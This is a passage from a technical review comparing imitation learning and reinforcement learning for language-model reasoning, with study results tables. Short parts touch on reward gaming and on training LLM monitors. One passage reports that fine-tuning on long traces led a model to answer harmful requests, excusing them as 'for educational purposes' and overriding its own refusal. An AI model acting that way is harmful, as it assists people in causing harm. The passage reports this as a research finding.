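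Like filtering, weighting data by reward avoids an RL algorithm but keeps the RL objective, so it is grade 2. DRIFT collects all its attempts once, before training, so it can only strengthen behaviour that the original model already showed. Mu and colleagues count this as a limitation, because RL might discover a better strategy. It also guards against reward gaming, since the model can't learn a trick that never appears in the data. RISE loses part of that protection because it collects new attempts in every round.

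Mu and colleagues compared several methods after training on mathematics. The scores are averages over three mathematics tests and three multiple-choice tests, with up to five attempts per question:

| Method | Type | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 46.4% | 48.1% |
| SFT on five-turn records | Supervised | 54.9% | 50.0% |
| STaR, two turns | Filtered | 55.1% | 52.5% |
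| SCoRe, two turns | RL | 57.4% | 52.9% |
| UFO, five turns | RL | 60.2% | 56.1% |
| DRIFT, five turns | Weighted | 60.5% | 55.6% |

DRIFT matched the best RL method without generating new attempts during training. But the test was easier than Kumar and colleagues'. A checker told the model each time it was wrong and stopped it as soon as it was right, so the model could never change a right answer to a wrong one. On a question with four options, a model that knew nothing would be right by its fourth attempt if it never repeated an answer. Mu and colleagues saw this kind of guessing by elimination, especially after training with UFO. On the mathematics tests alone, where guessing helps less, DRIFT scored about one point higher than UFO with both models.

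DRIFT also departs from its theory by training only on the last attempt in each record. Applying the weight to every attempt gave worse results, because the model learned to imitate the failed attempts that came before a success.

### Learning to repair programs

Programs are well suited to training on corrections, because running a faulty program shows exactly what it does wrong. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, used this on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Their method, SOAR, has a language model write Python programs that turn the input grids into the output grids, and alternates between search and fine-tuning:

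1. For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 programs. It then makes 3,000 attempts to repair promising ones, with each program's actual output in the prompt.
2. Fine-tuning teaches the model to write programs. A program that fails its puzzle is still a correct solution to a different puzzle, the one whose answers are whatever the program produces. If the task was to mirror a grid and the program rotates it, the pair becomes a correct example of rotation.
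3. Fine-tuning also teaches the model to repair programs, using cases from the search in which a wrong program became a right one. The sample includes parents that were slightly wrong and parents that were completely wrong.
4. The improved model runs the next search.

After four rounds on the 400 training puzzles, the researchers ran two more on the 400 public test puzzles. They had no answers for these, so they chose programs by how well each fitted the puzzle's worked examples. They then used a weighted vote to choose two final guesses per puzzle.

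| Model | One program | Search without training | SOAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 1.0% | 14.3% | 36.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 1.0% | 19.9% | 42.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.5% | 25.3% | 44.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 1.8% | 25.6% | 44.9% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 2.5% | 26.3% | 45.5% |

A vote over the programs of all five models solved 52%. This is grade 2 evidence that filtered training on corrections can work. One comparison isolates the effect of the corrections by using the same untrained model to write the first programs. Fine-tuning only the model that repaired them raised the score on the training puzzles from 34.8% to 42.9%. A single model trained to both write and repair programs scored 44.4%.

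SOAR avoids, or at least reduces, both failures that Kumar and colleagues describe. Each round collects mistakes from a recent model, which limits distribution shift. The prompt shows that the program is wrong, so leaving it unchanged is never the right response. The model therefore doesn't have to detect its own errors, which is the hard part of intrinsic self-correction.

The gains shrank in later rounds. Programs for solved puzzles became more alike, while those for unsolved puzzles kept some of their variety. Much of the final score also depended on pooling data from different models. Before the last two rounds, the 7B model scored 19.9% on the test puzzles after training on its own data and 33.0% after training on a mixture from all five models.

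### Corrections in images and in current training

*UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) also compares copying corrected results with learning on-policy, in an image model. A critic examines a generated picture and rewrites the prompt to fix what is wrong. If the request was for two red cups and the picture has three, the new prompt specifies exactly two. The researchers first kept the revised pictures that the critic accepted and fine-tuned the model to produce them from the original prompt. None of the settings they tried improved the model, and it quickly got worse.

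A form of self-distillation worked. The model generates a picture from the original prompt by gradually removing noise. At several points, a slowly updated copy of the model predicts the next step from the revised prompt, and the model learns to match that prediction. This raised the score on GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the requested objects, from 0.747 to 0.808, or to 0.818 when training used only prompts whose revised picture the critic had approved. The method's loss includes no reward. The researchers describe their earlier fine-tuning attempts as preliminary and suspect that better regularisation might have made them work.

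Correcting mistakes produced only part of the benefit. In a test with a newer image model on the harder GenEval2, a student that learned from critiques scored 39.4, up from 13.3. A second student, which learned from prompts that a rewriting tool had improved without seeing any picture, scored 32.4, so more detailed prompts alone accounted for most of the gain.

Language model developers now include corrections in ordinary supervised training. For *Motif 3* (2026), the developers used a preliminary model to find the decisions where it tended to fail in long tasks. They created similar cases, obtained corrected actions that took the preceding history into account, and mixed these with complete records of other tasks. They then started from the pretrained weights and trained the final model on the whole collection. The mistakes came from a model closely related to the final one, which should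 reduce distribution shift but not eliminate it. *Think, Look, and Revise* (2026) fine-tunes an image-reading model on records of finding and revising inconsistent evidence, but only as a "cold start" to teach the basic pattern.

### Improving for longer than in training

Most of these studies test only one or a few corrections. The best evidence that a model can learn an improvement step and keep repeating it comes from ExIt, the RL method of Jiang and colleagues. ExIt trains the model to make one improvement to an attempt stored from earlier in training, never a long chain of revisions, and rewards it according to how much better the result is. It favours starting points from which the model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, because the model can learn the most from those.

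The average starting point in mathematics had been revised fewer than two times. In testing, the models kept making net corrections through 16 revisions on most of the mathematics tests, though not on AIME 2025. Over those 16 revisions, average accuracy rose by only 2.0 points to 20.4% with the full method, and by 1.1 points to 18.7% with ordinary GRPO. Without any RL, it fell by 0.4 points.

A single learned step can therefore stay useful when repeated more times than in a typical training chain, at least when the model learned it through RL. RISE offers weaker evidence that this also holds for weighted imitation. Its models trained for at most two rounds and their scores kept rising over five turns, but each score comes from a vote over all the attempts so far, and a vote can improve even when the later attempts are no better than the first.

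## Direct comparisons with reinforcement learning

In the studies of correction, RL did better than plain SFT at one narrow skill. Other studies compared the two more broadly by training the same model both ways and testing it on problems unlike the training data. Early results strongly favoured RL, but part of the gap came from how the researchers did the SFT.

### Card games and street directions

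Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, tested whether models learn a rule or only the answers that go with it. In their card game, the model has to make 24 from the numbers on four cards, using each card once. During training, jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. In the test they count as 11, 12 and 13, and the prompt states the new rule. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, a correct answer in training is 10 × 3 − 6 × 1. Under the new rule, the model has to find something like (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3.

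In the other task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It turns by compass direction ("north") in training and by relative direction ("slightly left") in the test. Both tasks have a text version and a version with images.

The researchers first gave Llama-3.2-Vision-11B some SFT. From that checkpoint they continued with either more SFT or RL, using equal amounts of computation. After the change of rule, the models scored as follows, with games solved for the cards and single steps for the navigation:

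| Task | Starting checkpoint | More SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Navigation, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changes in appearance had a similar effect. After training on black suits, the starting checkpoint scored 23.6% on red ones. More SFT lowered this to 13.7%, while RL instead raised it to 41.2%. After training on routes in New York, the RL model scored 77.8% on 18 routes in cities around the world, compared with 16.7% for the starting checkpoint and 11.1% after more SFT.

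These results show that SFT can make a model worse at following a changed rule, but each SFT example only paired a prompt with one expert answer. In the card game, that answer was a list of the cards, their values and a formula. The data are grade 1, but they contain no search, checking or long traces, so the results don't test either of the methods that might let imitation generalise.

Chu and colleagues added earlier errors and a checker's messages to the prompts, but the model still did badly under the new rule. Their conclusion that SFT itself is at fault goes too far, because a prompt that contains failed answers is not the same as a written search for the right one.

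RL also had help during training, because the model could try each card problem up to five times and got a message from the checker after each failure. With only one attempt per problem, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by just 0.48 points, compared with 5.99 points when the model had ten attempts and the same amount of computation.

RL depended on imitation too. Without the initial SFT, every RL run on the card game failed, because the model wrote long, rambling responses that earned no useful reward. RL also failed to fix a model that had been given far too much SFT.

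### From mathematics to other subjects

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) moved the comparison to long traces. They first tested more than 20 published reasoning models and found that those trained with RL usually kept or improved their abilities outside mathematics, while those trained with SFT often lost some. But these models differed in many other ways, so the researchers then ran a controlled experiment.

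The researchers trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, Qwen3-32B wrote the traces, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers. For RL, they used GRPO and rewarded correct answers. The SFT result is grade 3, because Qwen3-32B's own training had included RL.

| Test | Base model | SFT on traces | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, competition mathematics | 13.0% | 52.0% | 55.7% |
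| GPQA, science | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| ACPBench, planning | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| LiveCodeBench, programming | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| IFEval, following instructions | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| HaluEval, spotting false statements | 35.7% | 2.3% | 40.7% |

The two methods scored similarly on mathematics, science and planning, but differed widely on programming and on tasks that need little reasoning. The SFT model's score of 2.3% on HaluEval is far below chance, since the answers are yes or no. The model must usually have failed to give a usable answer, which is a different problem from losing knowledge.

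SFT also changed the model's outputs more. In a resignation email, the RL model wrote only 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The SFT model wrote 158, including many uses of "Wait" and "Alternatively", because it had learned to deliberate over everything. These counts partly reflect longer responses, but the average KL divergence from the base model was also higher after SFT than after RL.

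### The same experiment with more training

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, suspected that such experiments had stopped too early. They used the same base model and teacher, with 20,480 mathematics problems and one correct trace for each. After one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, they found much the same pattern as Huan and colleagues. They then trained for eight epochs, or 640 steps, and tested the model along the way:

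| Training steps | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro, broad knowledge | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| 20 | 25.7% | 14.8% | 37.8% | 36.1% |
| 80 (one epoch) | 50.7% | 43.3% | 71.2% | 59.6% |
| 640 (eight epochs) | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |

Scores outside mathematics fell sharply and then recovered to above their starting level. Response length helps explain this. On programming problems, the average rose from 765 tokens to about 22,000 at step 40, then fell to 12,500. The model seems to have learned to write long responses before it learned to make good use of the extra length. Early responses kept pursuing unproductive lines of reasoning, whereas later ones were shorter and more accurate. The dip also appeared in most of the other model families tested, and when the traces were about programming instead of mathematics.

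Repeating training problems improved results. With 640 small training steps, eight passes through 2,500 problems gave 61.7% on AIME, while one pass through all of the roughly 20,000 problems gave 48.0%. Clear signs of overfitting appeared only with twice the learning rate, twice as many epochs and no learning rate decay.

They also varied the content of the data, with eight epochs each time:

| Training data | AIME 2024 | LiveCodeBench | MMLU-Pro | IFEval |
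|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7% | 37.5% | 61.8% | 64.2% |
| Long traces | 66.0% | 55.1% | 74.4% | 68.9% |
| The same answers without the thinking | 17.0% | 40.3% | 69.1% | 71.7% |
| Human solutions to the same problems | 14.0% | 20.4% | 59.0% | 52.8% |
| Long traces from Countdown | 41.7% | 43.8% | 65.4% | 61.3% |

Training on the answers without the thinking raised the AIME score by only 2.3 points, even though those answers still contained a clean step-by-step solution. Training on traces from Countdown raised it by 27 points, although the game involves only simple arithmetic. The procedure of trying something, checking it and going back must have carried over. As in the earlier experiments with Countdown, training on the record of a search helped more than training on clean solutions.

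The human solutions were the only data in the table that no RL-trained model had written, and they did not help. Many were short or had steps missing, so this tests ordinary published solutions, not careful human traces.

The gain from long traces depended heavily on the student model. On AIME, the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 11.0% to 30.7% and the 8-billion one from 12.0% to 47.7%. The smallest, with 1.7 billion, fell from 5.7% to 5.0%, while its average response grew from 7,100 to 29,900 tokens. In one response it found the right candidates early, then repeated "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it ran out of space. It did improve on MMLU-Pro, from 22.0% to 33.7%. Size wasn't the only factor, since InternLM2.5-20B, a larger but weaker model, gained almost nothing on AIME from the Countdown traces.

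Training on long traces also made the model less safe. The share of 300 harmful requests that it fully answered rose from 20.0% to 53.7%, compared with 23.3% after training on the same answers without the thinking. The model often began with a warning, then justified answering with a phrase such as "for educational purposes". Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to persist through obstacles and treated its own refusal as another one. The training problems were all mathematics, so a filter for harmful content would have found nothing to remove. Those who favour imitation for safety reasons need to address this result.

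The study overturns the general claim that SFT on reasoning traces improves mathematics but worsens everything else. With good traces, enough training and a capable model, the benefits extend beyond mathematics. The study doesn't overturn the results of Chu and colleagues, because their models had no long traces to learn from and nobody reran the card game with such traces. It also doesn't show that SFT is as good as RL. Ren and colleagues ran GRPO on the same problems for the same number of updates, and it reached at most 19.7% on AIME, far below the 66.0% from SFT. But Huan and colleagues had reached 55.7% with GRPO on the same base model, so this was a weak RL run. Ren and colleagues also warn against using the comparison to rank the two methods, since they did not match total computation.

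### Whether RL adds abilities

Even if RL won a fair comparison, we would not know whether it had taught the model to solve new problems or only made it more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally. In the second case, better sampling or filtered imitation might achieve the same result.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with their RL versions using pass@k, the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but with tens or hundreds of attempts, the base models overtook them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than its RL version at 128 attempts. During one RL run, pass@1 on the training problems rose from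 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 fell.

RL can make a model much more useful while narrowing the set of problems it can solve. Suppose the base model solves problem A in 10% of attempts and problem B in 2%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0%. Average pass@1 rises from 6% to 45%, but with 256 attempts per problem, the base model almost certainly solves both problems and the RL model solves only A.

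One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess the right number. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the RL model for 23 of 25. The pattern was the same on programming tests, which are very hard to pass by guessing. The base model also assigned fairly high probability to the RL model's solutions, although the researchers checked this on only two problems.

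A 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of fine-tuning, called distillation, can teach a model new ways of reasoning, while current RL stays within what the base model can already do.

Part of the reason lies in how GRPO learns. It samples a group of attempts at a problem and compares each reward r<sub>i</sub> with the group's average:

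$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\bar r}{\sigma_r}$$

Here σ<sub>r</sub> is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If 4 of 16 attempts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero (in practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero). The model therefore learns nothing from the hardest problems, as in filtered self-training.

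Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this limit. In each of three rounds, they found problems that the model solved rarely or never in 256 attempts, fine-tuned it on a teacher's traces for 20 of them, then ran GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. Across five models, average pass@256 rose by 9.8 points, while plain RL lowered it by 0.5. Despite the paper's title, the result is better evidence for combining a little imitation with RL than for RL alone, because the teacher's traces supply solutions where RL gets stuck.

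Other replies challenge the measure or the length of training. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) summarises several of them. One group counts a success only if both the reasoning and the answer are correct, and finds that RL does improve reasoning. Another argues that long training across many subjects extends the range of problems a model can solve. The paper itself argues that a crossover shows how training has moved probability between problems, but does not prove that the base model sets an absolute ceiling. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues more strictly that ordinary RL without outside exploration can only exploit, preserve or lose abilities the model already has.

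The dispute over whether RL gives models new abilities was still open in late 2026, though several new results favoured the view that it mostly sharpens existing ones. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changes a model's final outputs but not its internal representations of arithmetic errors. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that RL on Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 points and lowered pass@64 from 66.7% to 63.3%. It concludes that RL "does not expand" what a model can do, but the drop in pass@64 is weak evidence for this because it would amount to a single problem on a 30-problem test.

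*What RL Brings to Reasoning* found that, on AIME, 16 responses from the RL model had only 3.2 different openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model. In another experiment, the base model wrote its own responses, but a small fraction of its tokens were replaced with the RL model's choices. This mixture solved more problems in 256 attempts than the RL model did. A few of the RL model's choices therefore seem to matter a great deal, and the rest of what RL changes may just reduce variety.

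Most of these results come from modest RL runs on models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they are weak evidence of what RL does at the scale of the leading developers. A base model that finds the right answer within 256 attempts is also not a substitute for an RL model, because someone still has to pick out that answer.

### Distillation against RL on the same model

DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 compares the two routes using the pretrained model Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek trained one version with more than 10,000 steps of RL and another with only SFT, on the 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1.

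| Test | RL | SFT on R1's data |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

Imitation scored higher on every test, with a lead of 25.6 points on AIME. But this is a clear case of grade 3, because the teacher was a much larger model, with 671 billion parameters, that had learned to reason through RL. The comparison shows that a small model does better by copying a strong reasoner than by searching for itself. Someone still has to produce the strong reasoner, and DeepSeek concluded that going further might need larger base models and more RL.

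The result also fits the claim that RL stays within a base model's abilities. A larger pretrained model probably solves more problems at least occasionally, which gives RL more correct solutions to reinforce. Distillation can then transfer what the larger model learned to a smaller model that would rarely have found those solutions itself.

### Reward or on-policy data

Unlike ordinary SFT, RL uses a reward and trains the model on its own outputs. Huan and colleagues attribute RL's smaller side effects to this on-policy data, as do several studies listed by Ren and colleagues. On-policy distillation makes it possible to separate the effects of these two differences, because it trains on the model's own outputs without a reward.

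In this method the student writes a response y to a prompt x, and a teacher model then gives its own probability for every token that the student wrote. With P<sub>T</sub> as the teacher's probabilities, training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\sum_t\log\frac{P_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{P_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right]$$

The loss in on-policy distillation is the KL divergence from the student to the teacher, measured on text the student produced. Ordinary distillation uses the teacher's text instead. Suppose the student is working through a multiplication and writes 379 where the correct partial sum is 369. If the student gave the wrong digit a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.01, that token adds log 50, or about 3.9, to the loss. Tokens to which both give the same probability add nothing. A reward for the final answer would show that the response contained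 an error, but not where.

The method resembles DAgger, with a model in place of the human expert. Like DAgger, it avoids the distribution shift that undermined training on other models' corrections.

The Qwen team's 2025 technical report on Qwen3 compares on-policy distillation with RL. Both started from the same 8-billion-parameter model, which had already trained on a teacher's responses:

| Further training | AIME 2024, one attempt | AIME 2024, 64 attempts | GPU hours |
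|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | 90.0% | – |
| RL | 67.6% | 90.0% | 17,920 |
| On-policy distillation | 74.4% | 93.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation did better than RL with about a tenth of the computation. RL left the score for 64 attempts unchanged, as Yue and colleagues would predict, while distillation raised it by only one problem in 30. The computation figure leaves out training the teacher, which had itself been through RL, so this is grade 3 again.

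Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, repeated the idea in a 2025 post, *On-Policy Distillation*. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 400,000 examples, its student model scored 60% on AIME. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation raised its score to 70%. The company estimated that SFT alone would need around two million examples to reach that level.

So a reward is not necessary for the benefits of on-policy training, at least when a better model is available to imitate. Where none exists, the model may be able to act as its own teacher, as in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, by Shenfeld and colleagues (January 2026). With c as the demonstration that only the teaching copy sees, the aim is to

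$$\text{minimise}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,P_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)\big)$$

The student again writes the responses. The copy that can see the demonstration tends to solve the problem in the model's own style, so the student has less to change than if it copied the demonstration word for word. In the experiments, models learned new tasks better than with SFT and forgot less of what they already knew. The method takes extra computation because the model has to generate text throughout training. It also needs a model good enough to make use of a demonstration.

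If people write the demonstrations, this approach comes close to grade 1 while keeping the on-policy data that seem to give RL much of its advantage. Unlike a reward from a reliable checker, however, it cannot show the model anything absent from both the demonstrations and the model's own abilities.

### Looking inside the two kinds of model

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, compared the internal states of models trained by SFT and RL on identical data. They used a sparse crosscoder, a network that learns to describe the activations of several models with one shared set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature counts as specific to SFT if it matters much more for reconstructing the SFT model's activations than for reconstructing the other models'.

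The base model and its trained versions shared most features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, which settled early in training. RL made smaller changes throughout training and kept more of the base model's structure.

The researchers then looked at questions that the RL model got right and the base model got wrong. They picked out features that were more active in the RL model than in the base model on these questions in every task. Switching these features off made the RL model generalise worse, and strengthening them in the base model improved its answers, even on tasks not used to find them. The base model's improvement suggests that RL had partly strengthened something already present.

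Some of the behavioural gap may have simpler causes. On CommonsenseQA, RL raised the score of Qwen3-4B-Base from 20.1% to 50.5%, while SFT left it at 19.6%. But the base model was scoring no better than chance on this five-option test, so part of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right form. The SFT model also scored 13.3% on AIME 2024, the same as its base model. Ren and colleagues reached 30.7% with SFT on the same base model, so Shi and colleagues may have been examining a model still in the early dip. The features they found explain how their RL model differed from their SFT model, but nobody has shown that the same features would distinguish RL from well-trained SFT.

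### How developers combine the two

In practice, most developers use both imitation and RL. They usually start with imitation, which gives RL a model that can already earn some reward. Similarly, in parity experiments by Tsilivis and colleagues, RL worked only after next-token prediction had taught the model to write long solutions.

Even imitation training on one-token answers can prepare a model for RL. Martin and Roger (2026), in *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?*, trained models to flag harmful requests and dangerous actions by AI agents by outputting only 0 or 1. Qwen3-8B improved at the task even when it reasoned before answering, although it had not been trained to do so. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a harmful case above a harmless one, rose from 0.84 to 0.94 for harmful requests about cyberattacks. In a separate comparison, one-token SFT did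 about as well as RL applied to the reasoning itself, and SFT followed by RL did best. Martin and Roger stress that they had not tuned the RL carefully.

Another experiment used no human labels. Qwen3-8B reasoned about each case and labelled it, then was trained to give that label immediately. After five rounds of this, it was nearly as good as a model trained on the true labels. This experiment is grade 3 because Qwen3-8B had learned to reason from teachers trained with RL. SECToR uses the same kind of loop for addition.

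In DeepSeek's report on a large model, RL alone raised the pretrained model's score on AIME 2024 from 15.6% to 71.0%, with no SFT. The resulting model, R1-Zero, produced reasoning that was hard to read and mixed languages. DeepSeek therefore trained R1 in four stages: SFT on several thousand long traces, RL, another round of SFT on 800,000 examples that the RL-trained model helped produce, and more RL. R1 scored 79.8%. RL without any imitation of reasoning traces could thus produce most of the gain on this test, while the SFT stages made the reasoning more readable and came with a smaller improvement.

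The Qwen team followed a similar order for its largest Qwen3 model. It started with SFT on long traces, and then 170 steps of RL on 3,995 problems raised the AIME 2024 score from 70.1% to 85.1%. Another stage of SFT taught the model to answer with or without long reasoning, and a final stage of RL covered general tasks. For the smaller Qwen3 models, the team replaced most of these stages with distillation from the larger ones.
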